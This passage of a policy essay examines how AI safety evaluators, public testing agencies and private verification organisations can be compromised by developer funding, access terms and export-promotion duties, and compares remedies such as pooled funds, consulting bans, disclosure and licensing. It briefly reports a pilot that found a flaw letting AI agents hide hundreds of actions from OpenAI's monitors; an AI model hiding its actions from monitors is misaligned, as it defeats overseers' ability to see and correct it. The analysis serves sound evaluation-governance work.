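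### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job."

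Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang did not attribute her own dismissal to such contact, but she warned employees that they could be next if they worked closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI has not made the details public, possibly to protect confidential information or the researchers' privacy. A company that hosts evaluators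 does need rules on what its staff can share.

The dismissals could make staff less frank with evaluators, whichever account is right. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the three cases by giving staff a written list of what they may tell an assessor and promising not to punish them for sharing anything on it.

The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging it to keep working with outside evaluators and to support open discussion with them. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations. After seeing the November agreements, all three said OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access, and none of his colleagues could explain why this was necessary after the promise. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their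 view that access is narrower than Altman suggested.

### How access can bind an evaluator that takes no money

METR refuses payment from developers, but several of its agreements have given them influence over its reports. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text.

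The investigation of the Hugging Face attack followed a similar pattern. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of Reuters reporting, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. That is reassuring about the conclusions, but emphasis matters in a report that most people know only from its summary and news coverage.

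An evaluator may also hold back without any request from a developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies, and METR said it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. METR stood by its conclusions, and comparisons can mislead if companies share different amounts of information. But a buyer or legislator might want to know which company was doing worse. A company that came last might also refuse to take part next time, which would give an unpaid evaluator a reason to avoid rankings.

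In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that stayed in the building. Their access helped them find a weakness that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

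OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got only a broad summary ten weeks after the work ended. METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could redact the summary and that they could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. They accepted these terms without being paid, presumably because they would otherwise have seen much less of the system or none of it.

A developer that controls the scope of an evaluation can influence the result without editing anything. Suppose a developer has ten internal systems, two of which have serious faults, and an evaluator has time to examine five. If the evaluator chooses five at random, it has a 78% chance of examining at least one faulty system. If the developer knows where the faults are and chooses five other systems, the chance is zero. The evaluator would find nothing wrong with those systems or its own methods, and its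 favourable report would be accurate. An honest developer could cause the same problem by excluding its newest systems to protect its most valuable secrets, because new systems may also have the most faults.

Developers are now offering some evaluators better terms. In June OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's post, and in the summer METR could not disclose redactions. Under the November terms Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and at Anthropic METR can openly dispute redactions. The open letter and press coverage may have helped, but the companies may also have relaxed their terms as they gained experience with evaluators.

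One safeguard that the developers discussed in October could make evaluators more dependent on the companies they evaluate. Reuters reported that evaluators embedded at one company might be barred from working at another at the same time, to prevent leaks to rivals. An organisation could still send different people to each developer if the rule covered only individuals. But if it covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and would then have much more to lose from offending the one it chose.

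## Options for public bodies with both safety and promotional duties

A government has little say over the contracts between developers and private evaluators, but it can reorganise its own testing body. Biber divides the options into those that change the agency itself and those that use a second agency to put pressure on it. He also considers a more drastic option, where the legislature takes the hard decision back from the agency. In 1964 Congress stopped the Forest Service from deciding which land to protect as wilderness, partly because the agency had been reopening protected areas to logging as timber became more valuable. Congress has since had to pass dozens of laws to manage the wilderness system. It could not vote on every new AI model, so some agency will have to test them.

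### A separate safety agency

The simplest option is to give testing to one agency and export promotion to another. The head of the safety agency then gains nothing from a successful product launch, and trade missions can't take up the testers' time. The safety agency still needs developers' cooperation unless Congress gives it a right of access, and the president who oversees both agencies still influences its budget. It may also issue too many warnings, because a different agency is held responsible for lost sales.

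ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, wants Congress to move the American institute out of the Commerce Department and let it license developers. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that a bipartisan commission run the institute. The president would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, for staggered terms. If there were five commissioners and one term ended each year, a new president would need about three years to appoint a majority.

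Staggered terms give limited protection. On a commission split three to two, replacing one member can reverse a decision, and ControlAI would let the president choose the chair. ControlAI also doesn't specify whether a president would need a reason to dismiss a commissioner. If no reason were needed, the president could dismiss any commissioner before their term ended.

ControlAI suggests that the commission fund itself with fees from the companies it regulates, as the FDA does. A developer could not withhold a compulsory fee to punish a harsh finding. But if Congress had to renew the fees regularly, as it does with the FDA's, developers could use each renewal to press for faster decisions.

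A proposal published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that takes no position on it, would keep industry money away from standards altogether. In July 2026 the White House was reviewing a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Claims Journal (2026). The model was the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. In response, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, recommended separating three functions in both structure and funding:

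- Safety specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the industry would pay for them.
- Infrastructure consists of shared testing tools, which developers could fund through an engineering body.
- Evaluation consists of the tests themselves. Institutions committed to the public interest would run them, for example the research organisation RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology.

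This would stop developers from paying for a lenient definition of safety. It would do less to curb an agency's own wish to promote exports, which doesn't depend on industry money. It would also separate testing from standards writing, although the two share knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues expect the shared tools to make different evaluators' results comparable, but the people writing the standards won't learn from the tools which tests turned out to be useless.

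Biber thinks that splitting agencies is often impractical. He argues that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same land, because someone would have to coordinate them and would then face the same conflict. Testing and export promotion are easier to separate, but SCSP's *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a memo from a Washington policy group, warns that a new agency could be slow and expensive to set up and might struggle to attract staff.

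Leaders of the congressional committees that oversee Commerce may also resist losing its AI testers, to protect their jurisdiction. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, some incoming committee leaders were soon lobbying against a special AI committee for the same reason (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

A later government could undo the split by merging the agencies, as the Interior Department did with its offshore agencies. The government could also keep the safety agency separate but add speed or industry growth to its duties.

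### A statute that ranks safety first

Congress could instead leave both duties in one agency and write into law that safety comes first. An official who refuses to cut a test short could then cite the statute, and staff would know which duty takes priority. The agency would keep its experts together and need no new coordination. Such a law would also be relatively easy to pass, because supporters of growth would keep their programme.

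Ranking safety above promotion doesn't change the agency's incentives, because a minister may still reward export deals. The law must also specify how much safety is enough, since an agency that always put safety first would never approve anything risky. If the law requires the agency to avoid "unacceptable" risks, the agency decides what is acceptable, and its interest in promoting exports can influence that decision.

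Biber's evidence on the National Environmental Policy Act suggests what else such a law would need. Since 1970 the act has required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major actions. It also tried to make agencies take a neglected goal seriously, though it doesn't rank the environment first. By 2002 agencies were writing about 500 full environmental statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year.

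The biologists and other specialists whom agencies hired to write the assessments may have mattered more than the assessments themselves, because some of them gradually changed how their colleagues thought. Other agencies kept their specialists away from important decisions or paid consultants to write the assessments. Biber calls the overall evidence ambiguous. He finds that the act improved the details of projects more than it changed agencies' plans, and that it worked best where agencies faced pressure from courts, Congress or the public.

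Congress could require an agency to write a safety assessment before promoting an AI model abroad, and let outsiders sue if the agency skips it. This would lead to more litigation and, in some cases, long reports that nobody uses.

A government can weaken a ranking without repealing it by loosening the definition of acceptable risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* (2026) would guard against this with a rule that safety standards never fall below a level already set. The rule would protect good standards but also make mistaken ones hard to correct. The whole plan, including this rule, would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

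### Walls inside one agency

A third design keeps testing and promotion in the same agency but gives each its own chief, budget and reporting line. The head of promotion then can't take money from the testing budget or order a tester to finish early. The two groups can still share lawyers, secure computers and knowledge of the industry.

A public body can separate its safety staff from its promotional staff, but the separation ends at the official who oversees both. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write rules, receive incident reports and license private evaluators. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), but is also responsible for promoting American exports. The Under Secretary would be separate from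 the export staff but depend on the same person for the job.

Separating safety work from promotional work also requires funding. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that an earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. The bill as introduced did neither. An Under Secretary without a protected budget would have to ask for money each year from a Secretary who might prefer to spend it on trade. Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was reworking it in November.

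Other proposals keep more of the work inside the Commerce Department. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework would have NIST write the safety standards and have government and independent experts run the tests, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A bill before the House Science Committee (2026) would place a Center for AI Security and Innovation under the Commerce Secretary.

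*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the policy research group the Federation of American Scientists, would go further in combining the duties. It proposes a laboratory that the US Department of Commerce would fund and an outside organisation, such as a university or non-profit, would run. The laboratory would look for security risks in models, develop test methods, support export controls and help American AI products win trust abroad.

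The best argument for the laboratory is that an outside operator could pay staff more than a government office can. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the limit. A small version of the laboratory would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal's example of a larger one is an existing software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, thirteen times what the American testing centre receives.

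Federal rules require such a laboratory's operator to be free from organisational conflicts of interest. That would exclude a contractor with conflicting business interests, but the conflict between testing and export promotion would remain because Commerce would assign both tasks. CAISI, which also has both duties, would oversee the laboratory.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal favours letting the government choose the research objectives while the laboratory chooses its methods. This would partly protect scientists from pressure over how they run tests, but the Commerce Department could still ask for ten studies of Chinese models and none of American ones. The proposal could fix much of this by giving export promotion to another office and letting the laboratory choose some of its own research subjects.

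Walls between safety and promotional work are the easiest of these designs to undo, because an administration often needs no new law to do it. A Secretary can replace the head of testing or approve a budget that leaves the testers short of staff. An administration can also bypass the formal reporting line, as the White House reportedly did at the American centre.

### A check from outside

A government can also leave the mixed agency as it is and have others oversee it. An inspector general can examine whether managers changed a finding or ignored a warning, usually after the event. An accident investigator can work out why a dangerous product passed the agency's tests. Such oversight makes it riskier for managers to neglect safety, though it doesn't change what they want.

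A second agency can intervene before the decision. Biber distinguishes agencies that act as lobbyists, which only give advice, from those that act as regulators, which can block a decision. His example of a lobbyist comes from DeShazo and Freeman's research on hydroelectric dam licences. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had concentrated on licensing dams quickly until 1986, when Congress told it to take wildlife agencies' comments more seriously. It then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, and the increase was associated with greater participation by those agencies.

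But an agency can ignore such advice, and government bodies are often reluctant to criticise each other openly. The power to block a decision is harder to ignore. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult wildlife officials about projects that might harm a protected species. Biber cites a study that counted more than 73,000 consultations over five years. In about 130 of them, officials found that a project could threaten a species' survival, and 18 consultations ended with the project being cancelled.

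These numbers could mean that the check is weak, or that agencies drop their worst plans before they are blocked. Biber thinks wildlife officials often give in to political pressure, but that the act can be powerful when citizens use it in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee, which had cost more than $110 million, to save a small fish. Congress later exempted the dam through a clause in a spending bill, which shows that a legislature can keep a check in law and still exempt an important project from it.

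Two 2026 bills would divide power over AI this way. The American AI Security Act would have Commerce write the rules and the National Security Agency test models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after consulting Commerce, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under either bill, an official who wanted to protect exports could not make the decision alone.

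The second agency may have its own conflict. The NSA protects American computer systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may prefer to keep some flaws secret. ControlAI advises against putting the AI regulator in the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, or in the intelligence services, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for the regulator to work with AI companies.

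Outside checks also take up time and scarce experts. Biber describes how a plan to deepen the harbour at Oakland, California, remained unsettled after several years of reviews and lawsuits, partly because several agencies with narrow goals could each block it. The American AI Security Act limits the NSA's check to 30 days, which can be extended by another 30. If the government misses the deadline, the developer can release the model, so an administration could defeat the check by giving the NSA too few testers.

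### Publishing results and the reasons for overriding them

The last design lets a mixed agency weigh safety against exports but makes it do so in public. The agency must publish its test results and its testers' recommendation. A director who overrules the testers must sign a statement explaining why. Legislators and buyers can then see how much weight the agency gave to each goal.

Car safety is a working example of published government tests. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* explains that the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, measures what happens to the dummies inside and publishes the data. That agency can buy a car from a dealer, but an AI developer that dislikes publicity may refuse to let testers examine an unreleased model.

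This design disrupts coordination little, because the testers and export staff still work together. Its main drawback is the effort of deciding what an attacker could use. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: ratings for the public, detailed findings for the developer, and information about dangerous capabilities for people with security clearance. They want the levels fixed from the start because officials tend to classify more and more material without defined limits.

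Publication leaves the conflict in place. A director can still pressure testers to soften their recommendation, so that there is nothing to overrule, or choose tests that a favoured model will probably pass. Publication also works only if someone with the power to respond reads the results.

Secrecy can quickly undo the design, since a White House instruction was reportedly enough to stop the American centre from publishing its assessments. A law could make reports harder to suppress by setting a deadline for each one and letting outsiders sue when the agency misses it. But judges often defer to the government on national security, so the law would also need to list the facts the agency must always publish, such as the model's name, the test date and the overall result.

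### One bad result at an institute of 200

A hypothetical institute illustrates how two of these designs would handle the same finding. Of its 200 staff, 120 test AI models, 50 promote the country's AI exports, and 30 are lawyers, security officers and administrators who serve both groups. The institute can give advice but cannot block a release.

A domestic developer plans to release a model in 30 days, and a foreign government wants to buy it for its electricity companies. In 40 attempts, the testers get the model to help attack a power plant's control system 4 times. They estimate a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Fixing the model would take ten weeks.

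The invented example at the start set the alarm threshold at 10% for a safety goal alone and 25% for a mixed mandate. With those thresholds, the institute's current director would stay silent, and nobody outside the institute would learn of the result.

Under the first reorganisation, the export staff move to a trade agency. The two agencies can't share all their support staff, so together they need 42 instead of 30. Total staffing stays at 200, so the extra 12 posts come from testing, which reduces the number of testers from 120 to 108. Under the second, the institute stays together but has to publish its results and explain any override. Six testers switch to preparing these reports, which leaves 114 doing tests.

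| Day | Separate safety agency | Mixed institute that must publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The testers recommend a delay. The agency's head agrees, because 20% is above 10%. | The testers recommend a delay. The director disagrees, because 20% is below 25%. |
| 3 | The head informs the developer and the minister. The trade agency hasn't seen the result and keeps recommending the model to the buyer. | Export staff tell the testers that the buyer will use the model only to answer customers' letters. |
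| 10 | The developer warns the minister that a delay could cost it the sale. | The director overrules the testers and signs a statement that the buyer's plans are harmless. |
| 30 | The developer releases the model with the minister's support. No law makes the minister explain. | The developer releases the model. The institute publishes the result, the recommendation and the director's reason, but not the prompts that worked. |

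The model was released on time in both cases. The separate agency made its recommendation without considering exports, but the minister's office then weighed safety against trade and left no public record of its decision. The mixed institute learned something useful from its export staff, but its director used it to justify a poor decision. The buyer's plans may have been harmless, but anyone else could also use the model once it was released. A legislator who read the director's statement could point this out, and a director who expected that might have supported the delay.

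Also requiring the separate agency to publish would combine these advantages and leave it with 102 testers. If the government could afford only one of the changes, publication would probably be more useful for an institute that can only advise, because its advice has no effect unless someone hears it. Separation would matter more if the institute could refuse a licence, since its judgement would then decide whether the developer could release the model.

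The director of the mixed institute could also avoid an embarrassing report by shortening the test. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, there is a 1.5% chance that all 40 attempts fail, but a 35% chance that the first 10 do. Stopping after 10 would therefore often leave the director with nothing unfavourable to publish. To prevent this, the law could require testers to record the planned number of attempts before they start, and the director to explain any cut.

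## Options for private evaluators: payment, other business, disclosure and licensing

A government that leaves testing to private evaluators can still set rules on who pays them, what else they may sell, which ties they must disclose and who may do the work. Developers and evaluators could also adopt some of these rules by contract, without a law.

### A pooled fund, from levy to payment

In the Gujarat experiment, plants lost the right to choose their auditors, and a central pool paid the fees. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund on similar lines for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Companies would pay for evaluations but would neither choose the IVO nor influence its findings. The fund would work as follows:

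1. A law makes companies pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on the expected work, such as how much a model has changed and how complex the assessment will be, with a sliding scale for different kinds of firm.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. A public body approves its budget and fees, and independent auditors check its accounts every year.
3. IVOs bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
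4. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects plans that fall short on technical quality, security, expertise or staffing. Only then does it compare prices. If several IVOs qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
5. The company can object to the chosen IVO by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't ask for a different one just because it would prefer it.
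6. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the IVO finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and submits its final assessment.

Payment would not depend on the IVO's conclusion. The administrator would check only that certified evaluators did the work and followed their plan or justified any changes, so it wouldn't need to see the findings. A developer could not get a good report by withholding documents, because the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to judge. A neutral arbitrator would settle disputes over access.

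The fund would keep money in reserve to repeat tests and investigate incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block that work. This part of the proposal is the closest to Gujarat's back-checks.

Paying in stages removes the reward for leniency, but an IVO can still profit from careless work. Suppose it receives $2 million for an evaluation that costs $1.8 million to do well and $1 million to do badly. Bad work then adds $800,000 to its profit. Suppose also that inspectors always recognise bad work, and that failing an inspection costs the IVO $3 million in future profits. If they inspect one evaluation in five, the expected loss from bad work is $600,000, which is less than the gain. Inspecting three in ten raises the expected loss to $900,000, enough to make bad work unprofitable. Real inspectors would miss some bad work, so they would have to inspect more often.

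Kalkar and colleagues want such inspections, some of them chosen at random, and want the results to count when the committee assigns later work. But two differences between their fund and the Gujarat reform weaken the comparison. The fund selects evaluators on merit, whereas the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random, and it pays no bonus for accuracy. Because an IVO has to win every assignment, it will also learn what the committee likes.

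A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up than a levy, and could pay evaluators while legislators are still debating one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and suggests that leading developers pool money in a common fund. Their association, the Frontier Model Forum, would convene its founding members and provide the first money. However, the fund would depend on the goodwill of the companies under evaluation, and their association would be involved from the start.

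### Who pays for audit oversight in the United States

Kalkar and colleagues base the levy partly on the one that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to oversee the auditors of American public companies. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay the PCAOB an "accounting support fee" or face legal action, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees its budget.

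These fees fund the PCAOB itself, while each company still hires and pays its own auditor through a committee of its board. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for making an industry finance its own oversight, but not for taking away a company's choice of evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose something closer to the American arrangement, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its standards would need government approval. They also want urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

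Other arrangements in Kalkar and colleagues' paper come closer to assignment. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person". The firm pays, but the authority can appoint the reviewer itself. In the United States, drug companies' fees help pay for the FDA's reviews, and no company can choose a different reviewer. The FDA is a government agency, though, so work doesn't have to be divided among private firms.

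Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep users' posts, illustrates the limits of voluntary funding. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust. It could not withdraw that money to punish the board for a ruling, but the board needs Meta to add more if it is to continue. An AI evaluator with a similar trust would probably feel little pressure to please its funder in the first year, but more by the fifth, as the need for new funding approached.

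### Banning other business

Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of keeping large debts out of its published accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts while earning slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in July 2002, barred auditors from selling their audit clients several services, including bookkeeping, financial information system design, valuations and internal audit. Auditors can still sell tax services to a client if its audit committee approves them in advance.

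The ban reduces an auditor's financial stake in a client but doesn't remove it. Even without consulting fees, Andersen would have kept almost half of its income from Enron. The ban does more to prevent self-review, because auditors can no longer design the accounting systems they check.

Accounting researchers disagree about how much harm non-audit services did. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more of these services were more likely to meet or narrowly beat profit forecasts, and made larger accounting adjustments of the kind managers can use to move profits between years. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) replied that the result on adjustments depended on how researchers measured them.

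DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress and found no sign that non-audit fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no consistent link between these corrections and fees for financial systems design or internal audit, two services that Congress had banned auditors from selling to their audit clients. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor corrected their accounts less often.

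Unlike the Gujarat experiment, none of these studies had an independent measurement of the truth. Companies also choose how much consulting to buy, and those with complicated or troubled accounts may need more. The result for tax services may mean that auditors learn useful things from other work, or that careful companies prefer to buy both services from one firm. So the accounting evidence for a ban is mixed. New York's vehicle inspections support a ban somewhat more, since the inspectors' main reason to be lenient was their customers' repair business.

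Kalkar and colleagues would extend the Sarbanes-Oxley rule to AI by barring IVOs from selling repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate. A company that sold software for monitoring AI agents to a developer could not judge whether that developer's monitoring worked. Goodfire could keep helping OpenAI debug its training but could not assess the resulting model as an IVO. Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and running a joint business with it, unless the rule covered only Faculty, the unit that leads the testing. A rule that covered only the unit would be easy to avoid, because any consultancy could put its evaluators in a subsidiary.

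Such a rule also has to distinguish advice from findings, since a useful report often suggests how to fix a fault. Kalkar and colleagues would have the IVO describe the problem and say what evidence would show that the developer had solved it. The developer would then design the repair, and the IVO would test the system again. This keeps the IVO from assessing a repair it designed, though it may delay the repair when the IVO already knows how to fix the fault.

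The ban would be more expensive for AI evaluators than for accountants, who have thousands of possible clients. An evaluator that has built a good monitoring tool will want to sell it to the few developers that have advanced agents to monitor, and each sale would leave it with one fewer company to evaluate. Some evaluators might give up either their tools or their evaluation work.

### Disclosure, recusal and AEF-1

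Evaluators already have a voluntary standard on conflicts of interest, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. The developer under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. The standard also includes a checklist to complete for each evaluation. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) lists AEF-1 among the standards METR's staff had contributed to, and the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter names METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters.

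SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses in each public report which arrangement applied. It never accepts funding that depends on the result. Developers see its reports in advance and can identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

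These principles include SecureBio's control over the analysis and wording of its public reports. But SecureBio has Anthropic's lowest level of access, at which evaluators need the company's approval to publish. That requirement is compatible with the principles if Anthropic uses it only to protect confidential details. If Anthropic uses it for anything more, SecureBio would have to choose between its principles and its access, and AEF-1 cannot make Anthropic give way.

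Disclosure may not be enough for some serious conflicts. Kalkar and colleagues endorse guidance from 2025 that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or an immediate family member directly own shares. Recusal removes the conflicted person from the decision, so it doesn't rely on readers to correct for bias, which the experiments with jars of coins suggest they do badly. Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of financial relationships compulsory, and also propose cooling-off periods for people who change sides.

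#### The gaps in AEF-1

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 would let an evaluator look independent when it isn't. He lists five gaps:

- The checklist asks whether evaluators currently work for the developer or its direct competitors. It doesn't ask about jobs they have recently left, past consulting or pending job offers.
- The standard does not bar a competitor of the developer from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose any shares the competitor owns.
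- The rules on family, friends and colleagues are too lenient.
- The standard cannot prevent an evaluator's hope of future access from influencing its current report.
- Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman gives several examples of the first gap. One of the evaluators in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job, but the checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the team worked there. His source is METR's own disclosures, so METR had told readers more than the checklist required. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention his previous job. These examples concern questions missing from the checklist and do not show that either report was too favourable.

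The second gap could produce the opposite bias. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works at OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns its shares, one of Goodfire's owners would gain if OpenAI looked bad. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not forbid the work. Bak-Coleman notes that no public evidence suggests Anthropic controls Goodfire.

After Bak-Coleman's first article criticised the forum members' ties to the industry, people involved in the forum referred him to AEF-1. The standard's wording partly answers his second article. It requires, in general terms, disclosure of potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a reasonable reader would expect that to include a pending job offer. He would presumably reply that a specific question is harder to overlook than a general one. The forum could easily add a specific question, so he is right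 on this point even if every evaluator so far has acted honestly.

He finds better examples in science and medicine. The journal *PNAS* requires authors to disclose competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. A similar period for AI evaluators would begin before some of the leading developers released their first products, and a large share of the people qualified to do the work would have interests to disclose. A disclosure rule like this would still let them work as evaluators, which matters because excluding so many of them would be a serious problem.

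Two professional bodies for American heart specialists have a rule that goes further than disclosure but stops short of exclusion. An expert with a tie to a drug or device company can join the discussion of a treatment guideline, but can't vote on recommendations that affect the company's products. The rule also covers ties to companies with competing products, which would close the second gap. An AI evaluator could apply a similar rule to its former OpenAI staff. They would explain how the company's systems work and where to look for faults, and colleagues without such ties would write the conclusions.

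The fourth gap is harder to close because disclosure cannot make future access less valuable. An evaluator could say in every report that it hopes to be invited back, but readers would learn nothing from this because it is true of nearly all evaluators. A legal right of access would help more.

### State laws on audits and licences

Three American states passed laws in 2026 that create a role for private evaluators. The table follows Kalkar and colleagues' summary:

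| Law | Enacted | What it does | Provision on the evaluator | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | May 2026 | Starts a voluntary pilot in which IVOs assess AI systems | The state selects up to five IVOs and sets the risk standards | Not specified |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Requires a yearly outside audit of large frontier developers | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" | Audits start in 2028 |
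| California SB 813 | September 2026 | Lets organisations apply to the state for IVO status | Applicants must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" | IVOs need the status by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | September 2026 | Creates a public registry of AI auditors | Auditors must register | Registration by 2029 |

Illinois requires developers to have an audit but has no body that licenses auditors. California has a state agency that designates IVOs but does not require developers to use one. An Illinois developer could hire a California-approved IVO to do its audit, but neither law requires this.

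The Illinois law also leaves the developer-pays model in place. As quoted by Charnock and colleagues, it requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", so the developer chooses its auditor. In accounting, auditors paid by the client still count as independent if they own no shares in it and their fee doesn't depend on the result. If Illinois reads "financially independent" that way, auditors will still have a reason to please the developer, which can hire them again next year. The audit also checks compliance with the law, so an auditor could confirm that a company had met every requirement without deciding whether its models were safe.

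Connecticut's pilot gives companies a reason to volunteer, because a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. That makes a favourable report more valuable, so a company might look for the most lenient of the five IVOs. Even if all five were honest and each was right 80% of the time, a company with a dangerous system that tried all of them would have a 67% chance of getting at least one favourable report. The state could prevent this by assigning the IVO or by making companies disclose every assessment they start.

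Virginia has been more cautious and commissioned a study of whether independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be useful. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would let the state revoke a licence if an IVO lost its independence from the AI industry or its methods became obsolete. The federal bills would put the Commerce Department or its testing centre in charge of licensing.

The value of a licence depends on the test for getting one. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want licensing to start with what officials can already check, such as an applicant's expertise and quality controls, and to require validated methods only once they exist. They would license each IVO for a particular kind of work, so one approved to assess AI classroom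 tutors could not use that licence to assess hacking tools. They also suggest adding simulated cases to evaluators' ordinary work without telling them, as forensic laboratories sometimes do, to catch those who are careful only when they know someone is checking.

### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | Conflict it addresses | What it leaves in place | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund that assigns evaluators | Hope for the next contract; shopping for a lenient evaluator | Need for the developer's cooperation, unless the law gives a right of access | Good for a similar package in Gujarat; none from AI |
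| Ban on other business | Income from consulting or tools; self-review | The evaluation fee | Accounting studies disagree; some support from New York's vehicle inspections |
| Disclosure | Ties that readers don't know about | The ties themselves | Several experiments in which it backfired; others less negative |
| Recusal and cooling-off periods | Shares, recent jobs and job offers | Friendships and shared beliefs | Little direct evidence |
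| Licensing with inspections | Incompetence and fraud | The developer's choice of evaluator | Weak; New York licensed its vehicle inspectors, and those with more competitors were still more lenient |

The remedies address different conflicts, so one may not work without another. A pooled fund could assign a test of Claude to a consultancy that earns far more from selling Claude than from testing it. A ban on other business would not reduce a small evaluator's dependence on one developer for most of its fees. The best evidence supports the fund, but it needs a new law and a new institution. Evaluators, by contrast, could add questions to AEF-1 quickly.

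### Too few evaluators to choose from

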